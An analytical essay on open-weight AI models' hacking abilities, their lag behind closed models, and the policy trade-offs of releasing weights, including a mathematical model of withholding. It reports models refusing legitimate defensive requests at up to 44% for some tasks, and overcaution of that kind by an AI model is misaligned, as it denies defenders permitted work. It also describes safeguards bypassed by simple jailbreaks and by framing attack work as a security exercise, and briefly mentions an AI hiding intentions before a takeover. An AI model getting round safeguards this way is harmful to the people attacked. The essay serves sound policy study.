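AISI points out that defenders can run an open-weight model on private machines without sending data to a provider, adapt it to a particular job and rely on it not changing. Hugging Face needed such a model in July, when hosted models refused to read its attack logs. Its *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that defenders need the same class of tools that attackers can get, and that without open models only a few rich organisations would have them.

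Private use requires a lot of hardware, though. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the format American testers used to run its predecessor, the weights alone take up about 753 gigabytes of memory and need at least six of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips. A village school could rent the model from a hosting company, but it would then have to send its data off site. A criminal also has to rent or buy the hardware, but can choose a host that does not vet its customers.

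Some benefits that people credit to open release don't depend on it. According to Axios, Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. A company can find flaws and offer scans while keeping its weights private, as Anthropic does. But only open weights let people use a model without anyone else being able to watch, refuse or stop them.

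Opponents object to this, especially because users can remove the model's trained refusals. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most of 30 requests with an openly criminal purpose, even when testers used known jailbreaks. It refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit without giving a criminal reason, and an attacker can leave out the reason.

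Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that has stopped one attack can help stop millions more. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI told TechCrunch that this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's argument works better for browser makers, which can update their users' software quickly, than for hospitals.

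### How far open models lag behind

Restricting a closed model gives defenders time until an open one catches up. The usual way to measure this lag is to find the earliest closed model with about the same score as a given open model and compare their release dates.

In July 2026 AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks, ranging from 18 that suit a technical person with little security experience to eight that normally take an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. On the simulated company network that Mythos Preview had completed three times in ten, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. Open models from January to September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

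The open models were also cheaper. One full-length run against the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run. But V4-Pro did worse than any of the others, and repeating a run doesn't help much if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

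AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not tune its set-up to maximize their performance. It also tested only a few networks, none with active defenders. When a model stalled, the testers could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan.

CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability matched that of a closed model from February. But on ExploitBench, which CAISI also used, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, far below the 57.2% of the best closed model, Mythos Preview. ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch, then builds the most powerful exploit it can.

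The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious result on ExploitBench. The best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

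The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason for this weakness. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Fable's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained little about exploits. If this is right, safeguards on a closed model also hold back the hacking skills of models trained on its answers.

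But a developer can teach a model to hack without copying anyone. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2 more practice in simulated workspaces, where it earned rewards for finding flaws, without changing its architecture. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4% in Z.ai's own tests, a bigger improvement in exploit writing than the company had set out to achieve. Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another organisation with enough computing power and suitable practice tasks could have attempted the same training. An open-weight model's score at release is therefore not an upper limit on what people can make it do.

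Security researchers at the company Irregular later tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Three other estimates use different methods. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes work by Lyptus Research based on 291 hacking tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures general ability instead of hacking.

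| Source | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several hacking tests combined | About 4 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models in general | Length of hacking task completed | 5.7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
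| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days when the weights came out, 93 days on 3 December |

Lyptus also found that the length of task the best models could complete had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models lagged by the same amount of time, so they could handle tasks about half as long.

Raschka's two figures for one model differ because a lag grows every day until a better open model appears. Luck can also make a lag look longer than it is. *How far behind are open models?* explains that the first model to pass a given score has often had a lucky run, and that testers usually try more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to pass early by chance.

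These estimates do not settle whether GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say that similarly capable models "have now arrived". The ExploitBench scores of 54.4% and 57.2% are close, although Z.ai and CAISI ran the test differently. GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August, less than five months after Mythos Preview. But if GLM-5.3 lags closed models by six to seven months, it would be level with those of February, before Mythos Preview existed.

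### What GLM-5.3 adds to an attacker's options

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that people should judge open models by their marginal risk. This is the harmful side of marginal uplift, meaning the risk open models add to what closed models and older technology already allow. The paper set out six questions for estimating marginal risk and found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of them. It judged the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low in early 2024.

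Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox lets us ask the six questions again. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) imitated an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 hours in the fastest case. The attacker could read files on a victim's computer if the victim simply visited a web page.

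The published fix alone was rarely enough. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 used the fix to read and change the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections still kept the model from the file, so it added several more stages to the attack. Every attack on the newest versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. The same approach failed against Chrome, although the team spent about $100,000 trying.

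| Question | Answer for GLM-5.3 and Firefox |
|---|---|
| What is the threat? | A criminal sets up a web page that steals files from Firefox users who visit it |
| How large is the risk without open models? | Skilled people could already build such attacks, and Mythos Preview could do much of the work for approved users |
| What defences already exist? | Weekly updates, and layers of protection that force an attacker to combine several flaws |
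| What does the open model add? | Much less need for an expert, and a computing cost of about $1,000 per version |
| How easily can defenders respond? | Mozilla can keep fixes private until it ships them; makers of software that owners update by hand have fewer options |
| What remains uncertain? | Whether criminals could build the set-up, attract victims and avoid detection |

The $1,000 figure excludes most of the development cost. The team spent over $100,000 on the Firefox research, including building a realistic test environment, and only about $6,000 of that went on the six final attacks. A criminal starting from nothing would have to repeat some of the development. Publishing a finished scaffold would remove most of that cost, so for this kind of attack, releasing a scaffold could matter nearly as much as releasing weights.

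No provider, including Z.ai, refused the work. The team described it as a security exercise, and a criminal could make the same claim. The experiment therefore shows a lack of safeguards on hosted services as well as a risk from open weights. Z.ai could add a filter to its service, but users it turned away could run the weights elsewhere.

Asking what each release adds to the previous one also has a drawback, because a developer that always compares its model with the latest rival can justify nearly every release, even when the combined increase is large. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, Kimi K3 32.2% and GLM-5.3 54.4%. Moonshot could fairly say that Kimi K3 added only about eight points to what was already public, but scores rose 30 points across the three releases in about ten weeks.

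### A delay and a filter

Z.ai used its two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. The hosted model was already on sale, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so the delay mainly postponed use that Z.ai could not monitor.

Z.ai's work on safeguards achieved little. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's experience is consistent with these results. Two weeks also gave Z.ai's security partners little time, since the median organisation takes 43 days to install a fix.

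Moonshot instead tried to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The model's failure rate doubled, but its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filter removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

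Filtering training data may last longer than trained refusals, because a user cannot unlock knowledge the model never had. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this with biological weapons knowledge in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Their filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training meant to restore that knowledge, although they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Hacking ability is harder to filter out, because much of it consists of understanding programs and correcting one's own mistakes, which a model also needs for ordinary coding. An attacker can also supply the missing material, since exploit collections and textbooks are public.

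### Publishing the agent

Many good scaffolds are free, and the US defence research agency DARPA paid for some of them. It held the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help, and required the finalists to publish their systems. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems found 54 of the organisers' planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $152 on average.

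The publication rule suited the contest's purpose because volunteers maintain much of the software that companies and governments rely on, and few of them could afford a system like this. The scoring also rewarded repairs. A system could prove a flaw by crashing the program, without taking control of it, so attackers can reuse the part that finds flaws but would have to add the exploit themselves. Because publishing code does not ensure that anyone adopts it, DARPA also set aside $1.4 million to help the teams put their systems to use in important software.

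Academic prototypes are often more directly offensive. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, examined papers describing 15 of them. Thirteen mentioned ethics, and ten had published their code or other materials. The reasons their authors gave for the work varied:

| Reason | Prototypes |
|---|---|
| Defenders must prepare for attackers who use AI | 9 |
| The prototype is too weak for real attacks | 3 |
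| Other papers or ordinary security tools already do something similar | 2 |
| Attackers already use language models | 2 |
| Openness helps defenders and decision-makers | 2 |

The claim that an agent is too weak to do much harm may not stay true as models improve, as Cochise's better performance with newer models showed. The claim also did not always fit the results when it was made. One paper reported that its agent fully succeeded in five of ten simulated networks, yet stated in its ethics section that the small number of built-in exploits limited the harm the agent could do. The most common reason for release, preparing defenders, justifies telling them what agents can do. To justify publishing the code as well, an author would have to show that defenders use it in ways that the results alone would not allow.

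A group led by Richard Fang withheld its detailed methods, writing that the likely harm of a public release outweighed the benefit. The Cybench team, which built a set of hacking tests, published everything so that others could check and build on its work. Happe and Cito lean towards publication. They would rather keep a person in charge of an agent's dangerous steps than hide the tool, though human control restrains only honest users.

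There is still little evidence of misuse. In September 2025 the security company Check Point described forum posts by people who said they were using HexStrike AI, a free framework that connects language models to hacking tools, against newly announced flaws in Citrix products. Forum users exaggerate, so the posts are better evidence of interest than of success. According to Axios, the security company Dream found in August 2026 that someone had used open-source agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes what is probably the same campaign and attributes it to suspected Chinese actors. If a state was responsible, it could probably have written its own agent, so the case is weak evidence of how much free agents help criminals.

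The best-documented AI attack of 2025 used a closed model, Anthropic's Claude. In November, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic found the campaign through its own monitoring and banned the accounts. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer would have had records to search.

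### Did the warnings come true?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it wrote that the consequences of similar abilities spreading "could be severe". At the time, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos if such a model escaped control. In August, after GLM-5.3's launch, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

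Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, had already argued that restriction does more harm than good. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, wrote on 1 July, before GLM-5.3. His case against restricting closed models runs roughly as follows:

1. The same model helps attackers find flaws and defenders fix them, so the outcome depends on who adopts it faster.
2. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack.
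3. Skilled attackers can already get into any organisation they choose, so defenders have more to gain.
4. Attackers will mostly avoid closed models, where the developer can watch them, and use open ones that are only a few months behind.
5. Developers should therefore make strong closed models widely available, with monitoring.

The third premise holds for skilled teams, but opportunists cannot break in wherever they like, so they stand to gain much more than skilled teams do. The fourth is plausible, although the group Anthropic caught in 2025 used a closed model. Defenders' numbers and computing power help only if defenders use them to install patches, and system owners often take weeks to do so.

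The conclusion depends on monitoring, so it does not support publishing weights. Saxe argues separately for publishing them because, if American companies abandon open models, the world's servers may end up running commands from models under Chinese influence. He considers this far more dangerous than anything attackers would gain, but does not estimate either danger. Amazon has since released the weights of Ergo, a model Raschka places about three months behind the leading Chinese open model. An American open model can therefore serve Saxe's purpose without matching the strongest models available, which weakens the case for publishing the most dangerous ones.

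Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, disputed the warnings. In April, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* had accepted that the danger to computer systems was more tangible than earlier fears about open models. A little over a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert wrote that the model had crossed the threshold set by Mythos, that little had visibly changed, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He expected more incidents but no abrupt change. He considered the warnings of unprecedented harm a testable prediction that was proving wrong.

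A run of serious flaws followed in October, including PHP2Shell. On 25 October, Lambert (2026) discussed with a colleague whether they had been wrong, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*. Five days later, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was a poor word for a period of expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software. He also noted that Epoch AI's Firefox exploit is one stage of an attack, since a criminal still has to get people to visit the page.

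Lambert's comparison between April and September doesn't account for the security work done in between. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, Glasswing's partners had spent almost five months using Mythos Preview and had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Many remained unpatched, but a criminal with GLM-5.3 in September faced somewhat better-protected software than a criminal with Mythos would have faced in April. Either exaggerated warnings or a successful head start for defenders could explain a quiet September. And if GLM-5.3 is only at the level of February's closed models, its release did not test the effects of openly releasing a model as capable as Mythos.

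*There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) offers another explanation for the quiet. As of mid-September, Sanabria had seen attackers use AI for phishing and parts of their operations, but no increase in zero-days. Opportunists can still break in through flaws that are years old, so they have no reason to pay for a model to find new ones. If he is right, new exploits will become more attractive to criminals as defenders fix the old flaws, and zero-days could increase even without better models.

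A period without reported attacks is weaker evidence against a serious threat if people could fail to recognise that an attack used an open model. Suppose two views are equally likely at first: a "severe" view, on which the chance of a major attack of this kind within two months is 60%, and a "mild" view, on which it is 10%. If everyone would recognise such an attack, two months without one reduce the probability of the severe view from 50% to 31%. If investigators would connect only one such attack in four to an open model, two months without a recognised attack reduce it only to 47%. These figures are invented, but the second case is closer to reality because investigators seldom obtain the attacker's machines, where the traces of a model would be.

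October's flaws are equally hard to interpret as evidence against open release. For example, nobody has shown that attackers used an open model to exploit PHP2Shell. An attack counts against open release only if an open model contributed to it and the attacker could not have done about as well without one.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* distinguishes dangers that allow people to wait for evidence from those that don't. A superintelligent AI planning a takeover would hide its intentions until it was too late, whereas criminals using open models will do visible damage, perhaps billions of dollars' worth, and people can respond then. This is a fair reason not to ban open models based on a forecast. But the response could only affect later releases, because the model that did the damage would stay in circulation.

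Data on ordinary attacks could provide evidence of whether open-weight models help attackers before a disaster occurs. So far, these models are known to build exploits from patches when the source code is public, but Epoch AI has not tested them on compiled programs. If GLM-5.3 has helped attackers, the time between a patch and the first attack should have shortened more since August for open-source software than for closed-source software. Researchers could check this with decoy servers like GreyNoise's, which already record when attacks on a new flaw begin.

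## A mathematical model of whom withholding delays

Much of the dispute over GLM-5.3 is about who would have had an equally good model anyway, and how soon. A state agency might steal one or build its own, while a small water company would probably have to wait until somebody published one. If so, withholding a model mainly delays the water company. Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* puts this worry into equations. Most of the numbers in them are invented, so they can't settle the dispute, but they show what each side has to believe for its conclusion to follow.

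### Three groups and four policies

Commey considers a developer who has already built an AI model with strong hacking skills and has to choose how to release it. He ranks the choices by their effect on society, not by the developer's profit, and divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised gangs, can look for a substitute if the developer refuses them access. Opportunists rarely can, so the harm they do depends on how easy the release is to use. Dispersed defenders include hospitals, small utilities and volunteer maintainers. They protect one another, since a maintainer's fix helps everyone who runs the code.

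| Policy | Who gets the AI model | When it tends to come out best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Approved users of a hosted service | Opportunists would do great harm, and sophisticated attackers are slow to find a substitute |
| Defender-first window | Selected defenders, then everyone | Delay is still useful, but wide access matters too |
| Safeguarded open weights | Everyone, with safeguards that users can remove | Sophisticated attackers find substitutes quickly, and the safeguards deter many opportunists |
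| Minimally restricted open weights | Everyone, with few safeguards | There is little opportunistic misuse to deter, and safeguards get in defenders' way |

### What restriction costs each group

Suppose a group without access finds an adequate substitute at a rate of *λ* per year, so its average wait is 1/*λ* years. The substitute could be a stolen copy, another company's release or an account bought through an intermediary. In Commey's baseline, the rate is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait an average of about 13 and 17 months.

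The baseline discounts future access at a rate *ρ* of 0.35 per year, so access a year from now is worth about 70% as much as access today. Permanent access starting today is worth 1/*ρ*, or about 2.86 discounted years.

A group that has to wait gets only part of this. To find out how much, imagine that discounting is a risk, at rate *ρ*, that the whole contest ends. The group benefits only if its substitute arrives before the end. When two events arrive at random at rates *λ* and *ρ*, the chance that the substitute comes first is *λ*/(*λ* + *ρ*). Multiplying this by the value of permanent access gives the group's discounted access under restriction:

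*A* = *λ* / (*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*))

For sophisticated attackers this is 0.95/(0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09. For defenders it is 0.70/(0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90. Compared with immediate open release, restriction removes 27% of the attackers' access and 33% of the defenders'. Commey calls this *access inversion*. It happens whenever attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, but the formula is no evidence that they do. Swapping the two values, with 0.70 for attackers and 0.95 for defenders, would reverse the result.

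After *H* years, the chance that a group still has no substitute is e<sup>−*λH*</sup>. If the AI model adds *q* to the group's ability, the marginal uplift from release is *q*e<sup>−*λH*</sup>, the average amount it adds to what the group would have had by then. With the baseline figures and a horizon of one year, the uplift is 0.43 for sophisticated attackers and 0.47 for defenders. Opportunists have almost no chance of finding a substitute, so release adds nearly the full *q* for them.

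Defenders can be slower than attackers to find substitutes and still gain less from release. In one of Commey's counterexamples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the AI model is five times as useful for attack as for defence. After a year, attackers have gained 0.68 from release and defenders have gained 0.61.

### Whether defenders can finish first

A defender-first window works only if the selected defenders get protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. Say defenders finish at a rate of *μ* per year and the window lasts *τ* years. One of the two events, protection or substitution, arrives at the combined rate *μ* + *λ*, so the chance that at least one has happened by the end of the window is 1 − e<sup>−(*μ*+*λ*)*τ*</sup>. The chance that protection came first is *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*). The window therefore succeeds with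 probability:

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e<sup>−(*μ*+*λ*)*τ*</sup>)

Commey uses this to show that even a long window can have little chance of success. If defenders need two years on average (*μ* = 0.5) and attackers need three months (*λ* = 4), a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time. Even a window that never closed would succeed only one time in nine, because attackers usually finish before defenders.

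A more hopeful example uses the baseline speed for defenders, *μ* = 2.5, which means they take just under five months on average. Suppose attackers need 5.5 months, the midpoint of the four to seven months that AISI found open models lag behind closed ones. A six-month window then has a 48% chance of success. Doubling the length of the window raises the chance only to 53%, while doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 68%.

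However, a lag between release dates is not the same as a substitution time. An attacker with a stolen copy or a bought account needn't wait for an open model. Another attacker might need months after the weights come out to get the hardware and build a scaffold. An open model with the same test score may also be worse at the attacker's particular task. The 48% figure illustrates the formula and is not an estimate for any real programme.

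*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival model that treats release as a contest in weekly rounds. The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, while the defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. Giving a better AI model to both sides at once speeds up both, but the attacker stays ahead because it has fewer steps to complete. Giving it to the defender first helps. The estimated best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, which reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate release.

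During that window, the attacker is assumed to have nothing better than the previous generation of AI. Applying Commey's formula to a 168-day window, with *μ* still at 2.5, shows the effect of dropping that assumption.

| Attackers' average wait for a substitute | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|
| They never find one | 68% |
| 13 months | 58% |
| 5.5 months | 47% |
| 3 months | 37% |

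The 168-day figure is also less certain than it looks. Landolt and colleagues got their success rates for each step from five experts simulated by the language model GPT-5.1. They chose a cost of delay from the range in which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. With one vulnerability instead of two, the best window fell to 84 days. If GLM-5.3 counts as an adequate substitute for Mythos Preview, its release would have cut a 168-day window short.

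### When open release overtakes control

Control achieves less when sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster. Commey shows that in a simplified version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to ability, there can be a single substitution rate above which open release is better than control.

The reasoning takes three steps. Open release gives sophisticated attackers an ability that does some amount of harm per year, *S*. Under control they would have got the share *λ*/(*λ* + *ρ*) of it anyway, so release adds only the rest, *Sρ*/(*λ* + *ρ*). If *G* is the yearly net gain from everything else that release changes, open release is better when *G* exceeds this added harm. The two are equal at the threshold:

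*λ*\* = *ρ*(*S*/*G* − 1)

The baseline figures for safeguarded open weights give a sense of scale. They have no real units, and the calculation assumes that equal amounts of ability help defence as much as attack. In this baseline, *S* is 1.10 and *G* has four parts.

| What open release changes, compared with control | Effect per year |
|---|---|
| More protection from dispersed defenders | +0.606 |
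| Other benefits, such as privacy and competition | +0.260 |
| More misuse by opportunists | −0.211 |
| Lasting losses because nobody can recall the weights | −0.133 |
| Net gain, *G* | +0.522 |

The threshold is then about 0.39 per year, or an average wait of 31 months. Sophisticated attackers in the baseline wait only 13 months, so open release is better than control.

If *G* is negative, there is no threshold, and open release is worse than control however fast attackers find substitutes. In this example, *G* would be negative if misuse by opportunists were about three and a half times the baseline. Withholding an AI model does nothing to stop a hostile state that already has an equivalent one, but it could still be right because it would delay opportunists.

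If *G* is larger than *S*, open release is better even when sophisticated attackers could never have found a substitute. This requires the other benefits to be worth 0.84 a year instead of 0.26. Someone who values privacy and competition that highly does not need to argue that attackers would get the technology anyway.

### A scan of 2,048 sets of assumptions

The full version of the model compares all four policies and lets a large advantage for attackers do disproportionately more harm than a small one. Since nobody knows the right inputs, Commey chose a range for each, tested 2,048 combinations of values spread evenly across the ranges and recorded the best policy for each combination. In the October 2026 revision, safeguarded open weights were best for 43.6% of the combinations, a defender-first window for 31.3%, controlled access for 18.3% and minimally restricted weights for 6.8%.

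These shares measure how much of the chosen ranges favours each policy. They are not probabilities, and they change with the ranges even when nothing about attackers or defenders has changed. In the paper's first version, controlled access was best at 6% of the points with narrow ranges and 30% with wide ones, while the share for minimally restricted weights rose from 0.6% to 17%. The 43.6% is therefore not a finding in favour of open weights.

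The scan is more useful for seeing which inputs matter. In the first version, controlled access was best at 26% of the points in the quarter where sophisticated attackers were slowest to find substitutes, and at 11% in the quarter where they were fastest. Opportunistic misuse made a much bigger difference. Controlled access was best at under 1% of the points in the quarter with the least misuse and at 38% in the quarter with the most. The results therefore depend at least as much on how much harm people with little skill would do as on whom withholding delays, which is the question in the paper's title.

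The level of misuse also largely determines how long a defender-first window should be. In the first version's baseline, the best window was 1.72 years, which was only slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. With low misuse, the best window was usually zero, and with high misuse it was the two-year maximum. At the baseline speeds, defenders get most of the benefit of a head start within the first year. A longer window mainly postpones opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses.

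### Assumptions that decide the answer

Several of the model's assumptions are strong enough to change the ranking. One is that benefits other than security always follow the same order, with controlled access bringing the least, followed by a defender-first window, safeguarded weights and minimally restricted weights. The October revision varies the size of these differences but never reverses them. Yet a hosted service can be more useful than released weights to a village school that has no data-centre chips. If control and open release had equal non-security benefits, *G* in the earlier example would fall to 0.262 and the threshold would rise to 1.12 per year, or a wait of 11 months. Attackers in the baseline wait 13 months, so control would become better than open release.

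The baseline also includes the assumption that removable safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse. In the simplified version, they are worth keeping if they prevent about a third. Some models' safeguards may not prevent even that much, given how easily Anthropic's testers got past GLM-5.3's. One person can also remove the safeguards and post the altered weights for any opportunist to download. Many opportunists will not look for those weights, but nobody knows how many.

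Constant, independent rates simplify the mathematics but poorly describe how AI models spread. A constant rate means that a gang that has spent a year looking for a substitute is no closer to finding one than on its first day. Independence means that attackers and defenders never get their substitutes from the same event, but when a company publishes strong weights, both can download them right away.

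Suppose, for illustration, that shared releases arrive at a rate of 0.60 a year, and that private routes add 0.35 for attackers and 0.10 for defenders. The totals are still 0.95 and 0.70, so each group's discounted access is unchanged. But the time when only attackers have the technology falls from 0.45 discounted years to 0.24. The full model treats that time as especially harmful, so leaving out shared releases probably makes it overstate the danger that restriction poses to defenders.

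Another simplification biases the model against open release. The model counts the added misuse by opportunists for as long as the weights exist, as if opportunists would otherwise never get anything similar. If a rival publishes equally good weights six months later, most of that misuse would happen anyway, and the first release only makes it start sooner. The same is true of benefits such as privacy, which people could then get from the rival's model.

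Defenders may also be unable to use the weights they download. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, which rules out most of the dispersed defenders whom open release is supposed to help. Commey tested delays of up to nine months between publication and effective use. Open release became less attractive when defenders took longer than sophisticated attackers to start using the same weights effectively.

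### The numbers nobody has

Commey lists six things that the model needs and that nobody has measured. There is partial evidence on a few of them.

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported to maintainers 5,087 flaws that its models found in 680 open-source projects, and it knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026). This suggests that protection follows discovery slowly, but it doesn't give a value for *μ* because some of the reports were recent, maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic, and the figures don't show whether users installed the patches.

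There is better evidence on how often safeguards hinder defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests that students made to language models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals. The rate was 34% for analysing malware and 44% for making systems harder to attack. Students who said they were authorised were refused more often than those who didn't (21.8% compared with 11.6%), perhaps because people trying to trick a model often say the same thing.

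The three models in the study date from 2024, and developers have since introduced the vetting schemes meant to solve this problem. Campbell and colleagues also did not measure how long a defender needs to get a refusal overturned. In their study, Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with its safeguards in place, refused 6.6% of the requests. Commey's baseline assumption is that safeguards on open weights reduce the protection defenders can produce by 13%. The two figures measure different things, since a refused request may delay a student by a minute or lose them the whole competition, but they suggest 13% is not absurd.

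| What the model needs | Nearest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time for sophisticated attackers to get a substitute | The lag between closed and open releases | Theft, bought accounts, private models and time to set up |
| Time and cost for dispersed defenders to get one legally | Developers' targets for approving applicants, and hardware prices | The experience of organisations that never apply |
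| Time from access to working protection | Anthropic's count of reported and patched flaws | The dates of the patches, and how many users installed them |
| Harm by attackers who act only because of open release | Criminals' forum posts about free hacking agents | A count of attacks that would not otherwise have happened |
| Extra protection from wider participation, and whether the same ability does more for attack or defence | Results of DARPA's contest for finding and repairing flaws | How many maintainers use the published systems, and what attackers do with them |
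| How often controls block honest work, how long an override takes, and whether sensitive data can stay in-house | The refusals that Campbell and colleagues counted, and Hugging Face's experience in July | Rates for current models and vetted users |

Developers could supply some of these numbers. Anthropic and OpenAI know when they approved each organisation and how often their filters block verified users, and they could ask partners when fixes reached customers. The attackers' waiting time is much harder to observe, because a group that has stolen a model or built its own has good reason to keep it secret.
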